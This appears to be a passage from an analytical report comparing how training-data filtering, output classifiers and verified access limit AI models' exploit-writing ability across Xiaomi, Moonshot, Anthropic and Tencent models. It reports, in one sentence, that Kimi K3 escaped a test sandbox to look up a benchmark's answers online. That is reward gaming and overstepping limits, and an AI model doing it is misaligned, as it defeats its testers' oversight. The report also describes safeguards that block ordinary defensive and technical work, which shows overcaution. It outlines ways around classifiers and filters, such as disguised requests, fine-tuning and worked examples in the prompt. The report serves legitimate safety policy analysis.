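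Xiaomi's own Pro model rose from 0.2% to 17.8% on ExploitGym, which is more striking because its cyber practice consisted only of triggering flaws. The new score is about the same as Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898, or 17.5%, if Xiaomi used the same time limit and rules. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to twelve months. On this one test, an open-weight model reached that level in less than six. The simplest explanation is that general programming ability, together with some practice at reproducing flaws, carried over into exploit development.

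Closer comparisons give less support to the claim that exploitation skill follows from coding skill. The five newest models are within about six points of one another on DeepSWE, yet their ExploitBench scores range from 25.3% to 78.5%. A model's skill at long programming tasks would have given a developer little indication of where in that range it would score.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash and Pro are particularly useful to compare because Xiaomi trained them by much the same method. Flash did slightly better than Pro on reproduction, but scored about half as much on ExploitBench and a third as much on ExploitGym. Practice had brought both models close to the maximum on triggering flaws but left a large difference in what they could do next. That difference probably has to do with size, since a larger model can remember more techniques and may also reason more reliably over many steps. Filtering would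 limit the techniques a model remembers but would not affect its reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar separation within ExploitBench. Every model they tested could reach or trigger the V8 flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. The ability to reproduce a flaw seems to come with competent programming, at least when the model has the patch or a good description. Programmers do much the same when they debug, since they have to make a program fail before they can understand why.

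### Kimi K3 and the leading US models

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is strong at general tasks but lags in exploitation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested it before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) gives the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench averages. GLM-5.2, in the middle column, was the most capable open-weight model at hacking before Kimi K3.

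| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited completely, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 got about 60% as far as the leading models through The Last Ones, a simulated network, and scored about 42% as much as they did on ExploitBench. It completed none of the exploits that they completed about half the time. The gap is widest where the work is most specialised. An intruder in The Last Ones needs some exploits, but also has to search machines, keep track of passwords and keep trying things for hours, as an office agent might. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two US models finished it six and seven times. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16 but short of Mythos Preview's 22. On ExploitBench, K3 completed no full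 exploits and Mythos Preview completed 21.

The institutes call these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The network was also built with a route for the attacker to follow, it has no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Even so, CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

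The simplest explanation is that K3 was behind. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI had found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, and that the lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. Mythos Preview was three months old when K3 came out. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 47.9% on ExploitBench suggests that open models were at least catching up. Xiaomi's scores look comparable with the institutes', since its figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within a few points of the institutes' average for leading US models.

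### Other explanations for the gap

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven abilities. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect many programming examples but very few exploits.

If this is right, K3 was an unplanned test of filtering, with encouraging results. It learned programming but not hacking from a strong teacher model, and it became good at programming but poor at writing exploits. But the distillation is only alleged, and the material K3 missed would be a teacher's worked answers, not the exploits and writeups that remain on the web. K3 may also have practiced hacking directly, since Moonshot later found cyber tasks in its RL environments. GLM-5.2 also lagged badly in exploitation,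 and The Decoder doesn't make the same allegation about it.

Part of the difference may come from elicitation, meaning how hard and how skilfully testers try to bring out what a model can do. The institutes switched off the safety systems around the US models to measure their full ability, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain K3's low score. The surrounding software could matter more. On the public ExploitBench table, only one model besides Mythos Preview completed any exploits, and it did so on two flaws with the help of a proprietary system built around it. A better system might have got K3 past zero, but probably not to 20.

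Undisclosed cyber training would weaken Anthropic's explanation more directly. Developers rarely publish their RL tasks, and the cyber share can be small, as with the 4% in Xiaomi's mixture. Ordinary programming tasks can also train cyber skills. They often come from real repairs to open-source software, some of which fix vulnerabilities, and a model that writes a test to confirm such a repair is practising vulnerability reproduction. Anthropic's use of "explicitly" is compatible with this kind of training, and with CTF challenges in a general collection of puzzles, so either could have occurred without the company misleading anyone.

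Developers seem to get the skills of finding and triggering flaws with any strong programming model, whether they want them or not. Filtering out documents about those skills would hurt defenders more than attackers. Multi-step intrusion depends heavily on an agent's general ability to keep working without losing track. The evidence suggests that filtering might limit exploit development, because models with nearly equal programming scores differ so much in it. Model size, practice and training documents could each explain that difference, and only a change to the training data would show how much depends on the documents. In the closest comparison in Xiaomi's table, which involves practice, Opus 5, which Anthropic trained with less cyber practice, beat Fable 5 on both programming tests but lost to it on both exploit tests.

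## Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5: reducing cyber training in closed models

Anthropic says it has reduced the cyber training of three models since Mythos Preview. All three are closed, so people can use them only through Anthropic and its partners. This also lets the company block requests and choose who gets an exemption.

The first was Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, a week after limiting Mythos Preview to selected users. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that Opus 4.7 had weaker hacking abilities than Mythos Preview and that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", that is, to reduce them more than its other capabilities. This wording does not make clear whether the experiments worked.

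Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July, is more definite. The company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is slightly weaker, stating that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on such tasks. Avoiding cyber tasks requires finding and removing them, whereas a developer who merely doesn't add any may leave some in a general collection of programming exercises. The weaker wording also closely resembles Carlini and colleagues' statement that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to hack. If neither model had deliberate cyber training, it is unclear what Anthropic did differently for Opus 5.

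Anthropic does not say in either announcement what data it left out or at which stage of training. "Cyber tasks" sounds like RL environments, since developers usually speak of tasks in RL and documents in pretraining, but this is a guess. The Opus 5 card mentions "data cleaning and filtering methods", including classification. This is not evidence of a cyber filter, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has almost the same sentence, and that model came out before the company announced any reduction. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Opus 5's training data and methods as undisclosed. If Anthropic did not change pretraining, Opus 5 was trained on whatever exploits and writeups the company's web crawler had collected by May 2026.

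### Cyber scores beside coding scores

The table compares Anthropic's cyber results with one programming test. Most figures for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from the Opus 4.8 system card (Anthropic), and those for the two newest models come from the Opus 5 card. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the public version, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The programming score in the last column is Fable 5's. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for the cyber tests. A dash marks a missing score.

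| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.4% | – | 69.2% | 79.2% | 77.8% | 80% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 66.6% | 73.1% | 78.8% | – | 83.1% | – |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | – | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets it took over completely | – | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
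| ExploitBench: average capabilities out of 16 | – | 3.66 | 5.45 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
| Firefox: attempts that ended in a working exploit | – | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

(In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 entry points into open-source programs and no hint of where the flaws are. Anthropic dropped CyberGym for Opus 5 because the best models were near the maximum.)

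The evidence on Opus 4.7 is limited. Anthropic called it a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. Its CyberGym score was 6.5 points higher, but the two scores come from separate documents, and a change in the test's settings could explain some or all of the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, read its system card as showing cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's. If he is right, coding improved while cyber ability did not, which is the result a differential reduction should produce. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 scored only slightly higher than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 3.17. But any reduction was partial, because Opus 4.7 still reproduced almost three-quarters of the flaws in CyberGym.

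Opus 5's cyber scores kept pace with its coding, although Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Between the two models, the programming score rose by ten points, while the ExploitBench average nearly doubled and the share of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold. Exploit scores can jump after a modest general improvement, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in progress. Still, on ExploitBench, the publicly available Opus 5 slightly outscored the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public three months earlier.

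The comparison with Mythos 5 is more favourable to Anthropic's approach. The two models are within a point of each other on SWE-bench Pro and on finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz, but Mythos 5 took control of about three times as many OSS-Fuzz targets and exploited Firefox far more often. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic describes this gap as a deliberate result of leaving out cyber training.

The gap is less consistent when a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and judged it about as capable as both Mythos models at attacking small, weakly defended companies once inside. It completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. On a newer network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it got further than any earlier model, reaching step 22 of 23, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.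 Anthropic also ran nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Opus 5 solved 33.7% on average, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5. The results may differ because CyScenarioBench simulates defenders who respond, while nobody acts on the alarms in AISI's networks. It is therefore unclear whether leaving out cyber tasks limited Opus 5's skill at intrusion.

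### Why this is not a controlled comparison

Anthropic has not published a comparison between Opus 5 and an otherwise identical model that was trained on cyber tasks. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, so it is probably smaller, and size alone could produce this pattern. Xiaomi's smaller Flash model trails its Pro model at exploits in a similar way, and nobody would attribute that to reduced cyber training.

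The cyber section of the Opus 5 card doesn't describe how much cyber practice Mythos 5 had. If Mythos 5 also had none, something else must explain the gap.

The coding scores are not quite comparable either. Anthropic ran FrontierBench, a test of 74 difficult command-line tasks, many of them in science and engineering, and Opus 5 scored 44.4% to Fable 5's 33.7%. Some of that lead is due to the models' safety classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of its calls, which the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, while Opus 5's flagged 5%. The same could be true of the command-line test in Xiaomi's table, where Opus 5 also scored higher.

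A fair experiment would run the RL stage twice on the same pretrained model, once with cyber tasks and once without. This would cost much less than testing a pretraining filter. Anthropic may have done something similar while experimenting with Opus 4.7, but has not published such results.

### Source code, binaries and exploits

Anthropic also limits what users can get from these models. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model trained to judge them. As with the keyword list and classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, the check that takes less compute runs first, so the other runs only on the cases that need it. When the system flags a request to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it by default.

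For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into three groups. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. It allows ordinary dual uses, including searching for vulnerabilities. Fable 5's stricter classifiers also block vulnerability searches. Opus 5's classifiers allow these searches in source code but block them in binaries, and they also block penetration testing and exploit generation.

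Source code is the text programmers write, and a binary is the compiled form that a computer runs. Anthropic reasons that people with the source are mostly its owners, while attackers usually have only the binary. This reasoning works well for a bank's internal software but less well for open-source programs such as Log4j or the Linux kernel, whose source anyone can read. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, remarked that the rule favours those who share only their binaries. Some defenders also have only the binary, such as a malware analyst or a hospital checking a product it has bought. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes examine binaries for harmless reasons.

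The rule also lets everyone use Opus 5 to find flaws, a skill at which it nearly equals Mythos 5. An attacker could use it to find a flaw in an open-source program, then write the exploit by hand or with another model. Anthropic is betting that more owners than attackers will search for flaws, and that the owners will fix what they find.

The classifiers' effect on test scores is far larger than any effect Anthropic has attributed to training. With safeguards on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1% and Opus 4.8's from 78.8% to 1.0%, and neither model made any progress on the Firefox flaws. However, a real attacker would disguise their requests, which was not done in these tests.

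For Opus 5, Anthropic had another model play the attacker. The attacker had 400 calls per task, could see when a classifier blocked it, and could go back and try something else. It rarely succeeded at the tasks, which included building ransomware and exploiting Log4Shell. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours testing the safeguards for Anthropic and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two other contractors completed none. Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifiers are perfectly robust, and a criminal group could spend much longer than 100 hours.

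### Blocked defenders

Security professionals have had trouble with these safeguards since April. jcmunera, a blogger who writes for practitioners, warned that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that had worked with Opus 4.6 and said the refusals were intentional. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", so some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model.

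In Anthropic's own measurements, Fable 5's classifiers interrupted 26% of attempts at FrontierBench tasks, which are ordinary technical work. Some of these interruptions may have come from the biology classifiers, since the test includes computational biology. Anthropic also had a language model pick out the purely defensive conversations, such as those about fixing known flaws, from a sample of security-related ones. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did. Anthropic expects the new classifiers to intervene about 85% less often overall.

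Professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which removes blocks on vulnerability research and bug-bounty work and, for enterprise customers, on penetration testing. The program suits a consultancy that plans its work months ahead better than an organisation under attack. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Mowshowitz was astonished that the company had apparently tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude and had not obtained an exemption. He blamed Hugging Face, which is reasonable because it is a large technology company, but the owner of a small bookshop probably hasn't heard of the program and is unlikely to apply on the day of a break-in.

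### What access control changes

| Measure | Result in Anthropic's tests | What a verified defender gets | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less cyber training | Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at exploits, but the cause is uncertain | The same weaker model as everyone else | Use another model, or supply worked examples |
| Output classifiers | Opus 4.8 falls from 78.8% to 1.0% on CyberGym | Fewer blocks | Disguise the request, or use another model |
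| Verified access | No separate measurement | Most of what the model can do | Lie on the application, or steal an account |

Training reductions are the only one of these measures that also limits verified users. A penetration tester with an exemption can ask Opus 5 for an exploit, but the exemption can't supply a skill the model never learned. Classifiers leave the skill in the model, so one set of weights can serve both verified and ordinary users. The earlier proposals for separating these groups needed two versions of the model. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading because Fable 5 has the capabilities, and Anthropic's system intercepts the requests.

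Classifiers can also use information from the conversation that a training filter lacks, such as whether the user supplied source code or a binary. Their mistakes are easier to correct. Anthropic changed the classifier to allow source-code searches on Opus 5 that it had blocked on Fable 5 six weeks earlier. Undoing a pretraining filter would have taken a new training run.

For a developer in this position, removing documents would mainly help in the few cases where an attacker defeats the classifiers, but it would make the model less useful to programmers and defenders every day. This is a strong argument against a broad pretraining filter for closed models, provided the classifiers hold up about as well as they did in Anthropic's tests.

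The argument is weaker against cutting back RL practice. Anthropic judges how serious a jailbreak is partly by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, so the same jailbreak is less serious on a model that writes poor exploits. Cutting back practice also doesn't require deleting material that explains how attacks work, so the model can still read an advisory or help write a detection rule. Opus 5 kept its programming and flaw-finding skills without deliberate cyber practice, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it practiced by accident.

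Access control also depends on the weights staying secret. Anyone who stole Opus 5's weights could run the model without classifiers and without applying for access, and would be limited only by what Anthropic had left out of its training.

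## Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber data removed before an open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up safeguards such as the classifiers and verified access that Anthropic uses for Opus 5. Its lasting influence is mainly over what the model learned in training. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, when it was about to publish the weights. It had removed security material from two stages of training. It had also trained a version with that material left in and tested both, a comparison Anthropic hasn't published for any of its models.

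Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the new model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", the model that the US and British institutes tested in July. The main change is much more reinforcement learning, run jointly across what Moonshot calls "hundreds of downstream domains". The post is a product announcement and gives no information about training data or compute, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

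### How the security material got in

Maier reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rise steadily as it scaled up post-training, and traced the rise to security-related text in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mixture. The News International describes those tasks as vulnerability research. According to Maier, Moonshot had not deliberately trained the model to hack.

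Security tasks could accumulate in a mixture that covers hundreds of domains without anyone deciding that the model should practise attacks. Mid-training corpora favour instructive technical text, which includes good writeups of how somebody broke into a mail server. Programming tasks for RL can come from vulnerability fixes.

This finding reduces how much we can learn from Anthropic's statement that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to hack. Moonshot could truthfully have said the same of its unfiltered version, whose training data included security material at both stages.

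*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks, including ordinary programming and debugging. Neither Antipov nor Maier describes how the company identified the security-related data or how much of it there was. RL tasks are probably easier to sort than mid-training documents, which lack the known source and scoring program that come with each task. For example, a task scored by whether the model captured a hidden string is plainly a CTF exercise.

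Debugging tasks must have been hard to classify, because asking the model to crash a program and then repair it can also train it to reproduce vulnerabilities. Removing such tasks would make the model somewhat worse at fixing programs, but keeping them would leave in some training on how to attack.

### The test and the scores

Moonshot compared the two versions on xdev-bench-hard, a test it built itself and has not published. Antipov writes that the tasks use real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the server software Node.js, the JavaScript engine JavaScriptCore, the mail server Exim and VirGL, a graphics component for virtual machines. The model is given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. It gets up to three attempts per task, with no strict limit on time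 or output length. According to Maier, the programs' defences are switched on, so the conditions are fairly realistic apart from the hint.

The table lists the exploit scores beside the coding scores in Moonshot's announcement. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the figure for DeepSeek's open-weight model, which also comes from Moonshot's own testing. The last column gives scores on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks. A dash marks a score that does not appear in the announcement or the reports on it.

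| Model | xdev-bench-hard (exploits) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | – | 55.95% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | – | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 66.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 58.2% | – |

Removing the data lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, or about a tenth. By that measure the filter did little, since an attacker with the released model still gets a working exploit for about four targets in five. However, the filter also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%.

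The success rate is the better guide for an attacker who needs one exploit for one program, but the failure rate matters more when an attack needs several exploits. For example, an attacker taking over a computer through a web page may need one exploit for the JavaScript engine, a second to escape the browser's sandbox and a third for the operating system. If each exploit worked independently at the rate in the table, the unfiltered version would complete all three 74% of the time (0.905³), and the released version 53% (0.81³).

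The three attempts also hide part of the loss. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p* would solve a task within three attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)³

Solving for *p* gives 54% for the unfiltered version, 43% for the released one and 13% for K3. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only illustrative. If they are roughly right, an attacker using the released model would need about 2.4 attempts per exploit instead of 1.8, which adds little effort when attempts are automatic.

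The filter looks weaker when K3 is the baseline. K3.1 Pro's extra training raised the exploit score by 57 points without the filter and by 48 points with it, so the filter cancelled about a sixth of the gain. Antipov reports Moonshot's explanation that better programming, bug-finding and persistence over long sequences of actions improve hacking automatically, even after deliberate training in hacking stops.

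### How much weight the numbers can bear

All four exploit scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, of which K3 solved 7, the released model 17, DeepSeek 18 and the unfiltered version 19. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the only test sizes up to 100 that produce these percentages are 21, 42, 63 and 84. Moonshot may have averaged several runs, in which case the test size can't be inferred this way.

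If the test has 21 tasks, the measured effect of the filter is two exploits, and the doubled failure rate comes from four failures instead of two. Two equally skilled models that failed six tasks between them would show a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in three. With 84 tasks, the gap would be eight exploits, and chance would be a much less likely explanation, though it still couldn't be dismissed. The direction of the effect Moonshot reports is plausible, since a model that has practised less should do worse, but its size is very uncertain.

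The filter may have lowered the model's score partly by removing answers to the test, as well as by reducing its skill. Maier says the test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and mid-training data can be quite recent. If that data included writeups or proof-of-concept exploits for a few of the same flaws, the unfiltered version may have remembered them. Removing them would then lower the score without making the model any worse at flaws it had never read about. A similar problem arises if a model can reach the internet during a test. According to Constantin, K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's test environment was isolated, but nobody outside the company has checked how well.

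On the other hand, the test may understate the effect. A model that solves 90.5% of the tasks can't score much higher, so a harder test might show a larger gap between the two versions. This test also seems easier than some others, since K3 solves a third of xdev-bench-hard but in July completed none of the 41 exploits on ExploitBench. The different targets, the hints or the unlimited time may explain this.

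The comparison is also one-sided, because Maier, Antipov and Constantin all give exploit scores for both versions but none gives a coding score for the unfiltered one. Moonshot says that it preserved general programming ability, and 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a good result, but that score doesn't show that filtering did no harm to coding. On Moonshot's long-horizon coding test, K3.1 Pro scored only about five points higher than K3. If it would have gained two more without the filter, nobody could tell from the released model's score, and the loss would be large compared with the improvement Moonshot advertised.

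Moonshot also seems to have published no comparison of the two versions on defensive work, such as patching, reviewing code and writing detection rules. Such a comparison would help answer this report's second question, which is what a model loses when the data is removed. The removed tasks taught skills that a maintainer needs to find flaws in an old program, reproduce them and judge which to fix first. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that the company concedes K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models.

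Even so, this is a better experiment than Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which may differ in size and much else. Antipov writes that Moonshot built its two versions by the same scheme. But Moonshot changed mid-training and RL together, so we can't tell whether reading about attacks or practising them mattered more. Training two more versions, each with only one stage filtered, would have settled that, but it would have been expensive at this scale.

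### A filter near the end of training

K3.1 Pro shares its pretrained base with K3, and Moonshot reports no filtering of the pretraining data. The base was presumably trained on whatever CVE entries, writeups and exploits Moonshot's web crawl contained. The experiment therefore measures the effect of withholding additional security material after pretraining, and provides almost no evidence about models never trained on such material.

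The phrase "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" also leaves it unclear whether Moonshot began the new training from the finished K3 or from the earlier pretrained checkpoint. If it began from the finished K3, the filtered version had already been trained on the security text and tasks in K3's own mid-training and RL. In that case, the filter could hardly have brought the model below K3's 33.3%, unless later training had made it forget. Starting from the pretrained checkpoint would have avoided that earlier exposure.

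General training can build on knowledge a model already has. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 trailed the strongest closed models less in basic security knowledge than in reliability. K3 had more trouble keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks, and RL on long programming tasks trains both skills. If a model knows how exploits work but loses track during long tasks, this training could make it much better at writing exploits without any more security data.

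K3's other scores fit this account. Li and colleagues ran K3 on CyberGym in their work on the Feyospace models and measured 82.9%, so it was good at triggering known flaws. It did much worse on the rest of the job, where one mistake in a long sequence can ruin the exploit, and scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test.

The same researchers also found contrary evidence when they compared models before and after coding-oriented post-training, which did not reliably improve performance on CTF exercises. The effect ranged from a substantial loss to a clear gain, depending on whether the training data taught the kind of reasoning that security work requires. The kind of coding practice may therefore matter more than coding practice in general. Moonshot's remaining tasks may have included many, such as memory debugging, that resemble exploit writing without mentioning it.

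Measuring what the security documents contribute would require pretraining two large models from scratch, one with security text and one without. No one seems to have published such a comparison using models large enough to carry out attacks. Roland and colleagues came closest, but their models were tiny and they tested only text prediction. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. A company probably wouldn't pay to pretrain a model of that size twice for an experiment, so a test on models with tens of billions of parameters seems more likely, if anyone runs one.

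The stage of filtering also limits what the biology results imply. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning, but their pretraining data had been filtered as well as their mid-training data, and Rathi and Radford's measurements also suggest that filtering works better early. A model whose base was trained on the material is closer to the unlearned models, which quickly recovered the knowledge, though Moonshot never trained its model against that knowledge and so may not have suppressed any of it.

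### Why Moonshot gave open weights as the reason

Moonshot's stated rule, quoted in The Indian Express, is not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can't withdraw or correct weights once people have downloaded them. The company also wants capability to spread gradually, according to Maier, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

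The rule limits an open model only relative to other models, so each stronger closed model permits a stronger open one some months later. The Decoder reports that AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If the lag keeps shrinking, the rule will protect defenders for less time. A few months is still useful if system owners use them to patch.

Comparing an open model with closed ones can understate its risk, because classifiers make it hard for attackers to use a closed model's full ability. An open model could therefore be less capable than every closed one and still be the most useful hacking tool that an ordinary criminal can obtain.

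Other open-weight models are a fairer comparison, and the filter may have made a difference there. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which people could already download, by 4.8 points, while the released version scores 4.7 points below it. In a 21-task test, each margin would be one exploit. If Moonshot's figures are right, the unfiltered version would have been the best exploit writer among open models, and filtering denied attackers whatever they would have gained from that.

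Moonshot argues that openness also helps defenders, since more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has properly audited. This is a good argument for releasing weights, because a hospital that can't send its code to an outside company can still run a model on its own machines. But it is hard to reconcile with the filter, because auditing old code for flaws is vulnerability research, and Moonshot removed vulnerability-research tasks. The two policies are consistent only if the model remains good enough at finding flaws while becoming worse at exploiting them, and the published scores don't measure finding flaws separately.

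Open release also makes it harder to correct a filter that removes too little, because every copy already downloaded keeps the offensive ability. If the filter removes too much, the developer can publish a corrected model later, and a security company can fine-tune the released one on defensive text. The Decoder quotes AISI as calling the growing skill of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This difference is the strongest reason to accept more collateral damage from filtering in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, at least when the model would be the best of its kind. If other models have already surpassed it, the downloaded copies add little risk, and this reason mostly no longer applies.

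*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* raises a difficulty that applies to any such decision.

According to this 2026 paper, evaluations may be better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If so, a developer has no clear sign of when an open release is too risky. Moonshot's test shows that K3.1 Pro can exploit difficult targets, but it can't show that the model is safe to publish. The claim that the model is "behind the frontier" is used in place of a judgement about safety.

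### After the weights came out

Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 4 November, as promised. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. It lists two conditions: companies that sell access to the model and earn more than \$20 million a year need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

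The 81.0% is Moonshot's own figure. Outsiders could now check the scores, but by late November no independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability seems to have appeared, and Moonshot doesn't seem to have published a technical report.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a 23 November study by the Israeli firm A Security that tested rivals of K3.1 Pro but not K3.1 Pro itself. The firm planted 14 vulnerabilities in each of several web applications built for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models. It cost \$0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with \$9.54 to \$31.85 for the closed models. These figures leave out parts of the system, such as the initial search for leads.

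The model-testing company Vals ran attacks on simulated company networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack with the DeepSeek model cost \$2 to \$3.

These results weaken the case for Moonshot's filter as protection, because an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro lacking can download a competing model. The head of Vals thinks the low price of open models gives security teams a strong reason to choose them, so a filter that weakened all open models would also affect many of the people it was meant to protect.

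An attacker could also try to restore what Moonshot removed. In late October, Antipov wrote that nobody knew how hard this would be, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method would hold. No report on the announcement mentions a fine-tuning test. The general technique is public, since Li and colleagues used fine-tuning to make other open-weight models better at reproduction.

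The model's size would make it hard for a small criminal group to fine-tune. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, several times the memory of a typical eight-processor AI server, and training needs more memory than running the model does. But a single well-equipped group could fine-tune it once and share the result with everyone else.

Many attackers wouldn't need to retrain the model. K3.1 Pro can read a million tokens at once, enough for about fifty of the long CTF writeups in RedSage's collection, so a user can include worked examples in the prompt. Moonshot could also measure how much of the missing skill this restores.

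Moonshot still has the unfiltered version, so it could run the fine-tuning test more easily than anyone else. It would train both versions on the same exploit examples and count how many the filtered one needs to catch up. If a few hundred examples are enough, the filter would delay attackers by only about an afternoon.

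## Tencent Hy4 and the search for narrower filter targets

Moonshot seems to have removed security material from two training stages without separating attack from defence. Twelve days after Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat, described a more selective cut. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish the weights soon afterwards. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company restricted the model's security training to defensive uses, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses.

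### What Tencent kept and removed

Reports differ slightly on what Tencent removed. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, a shorter version of the same story, gives exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing as examples, so other material may also have been removed. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, mentions only data on exploiting vulnerabilities. The difference matters to malware analysts, who could work with a model trained without exploits but would find one trained without reverse engineering material less useful.

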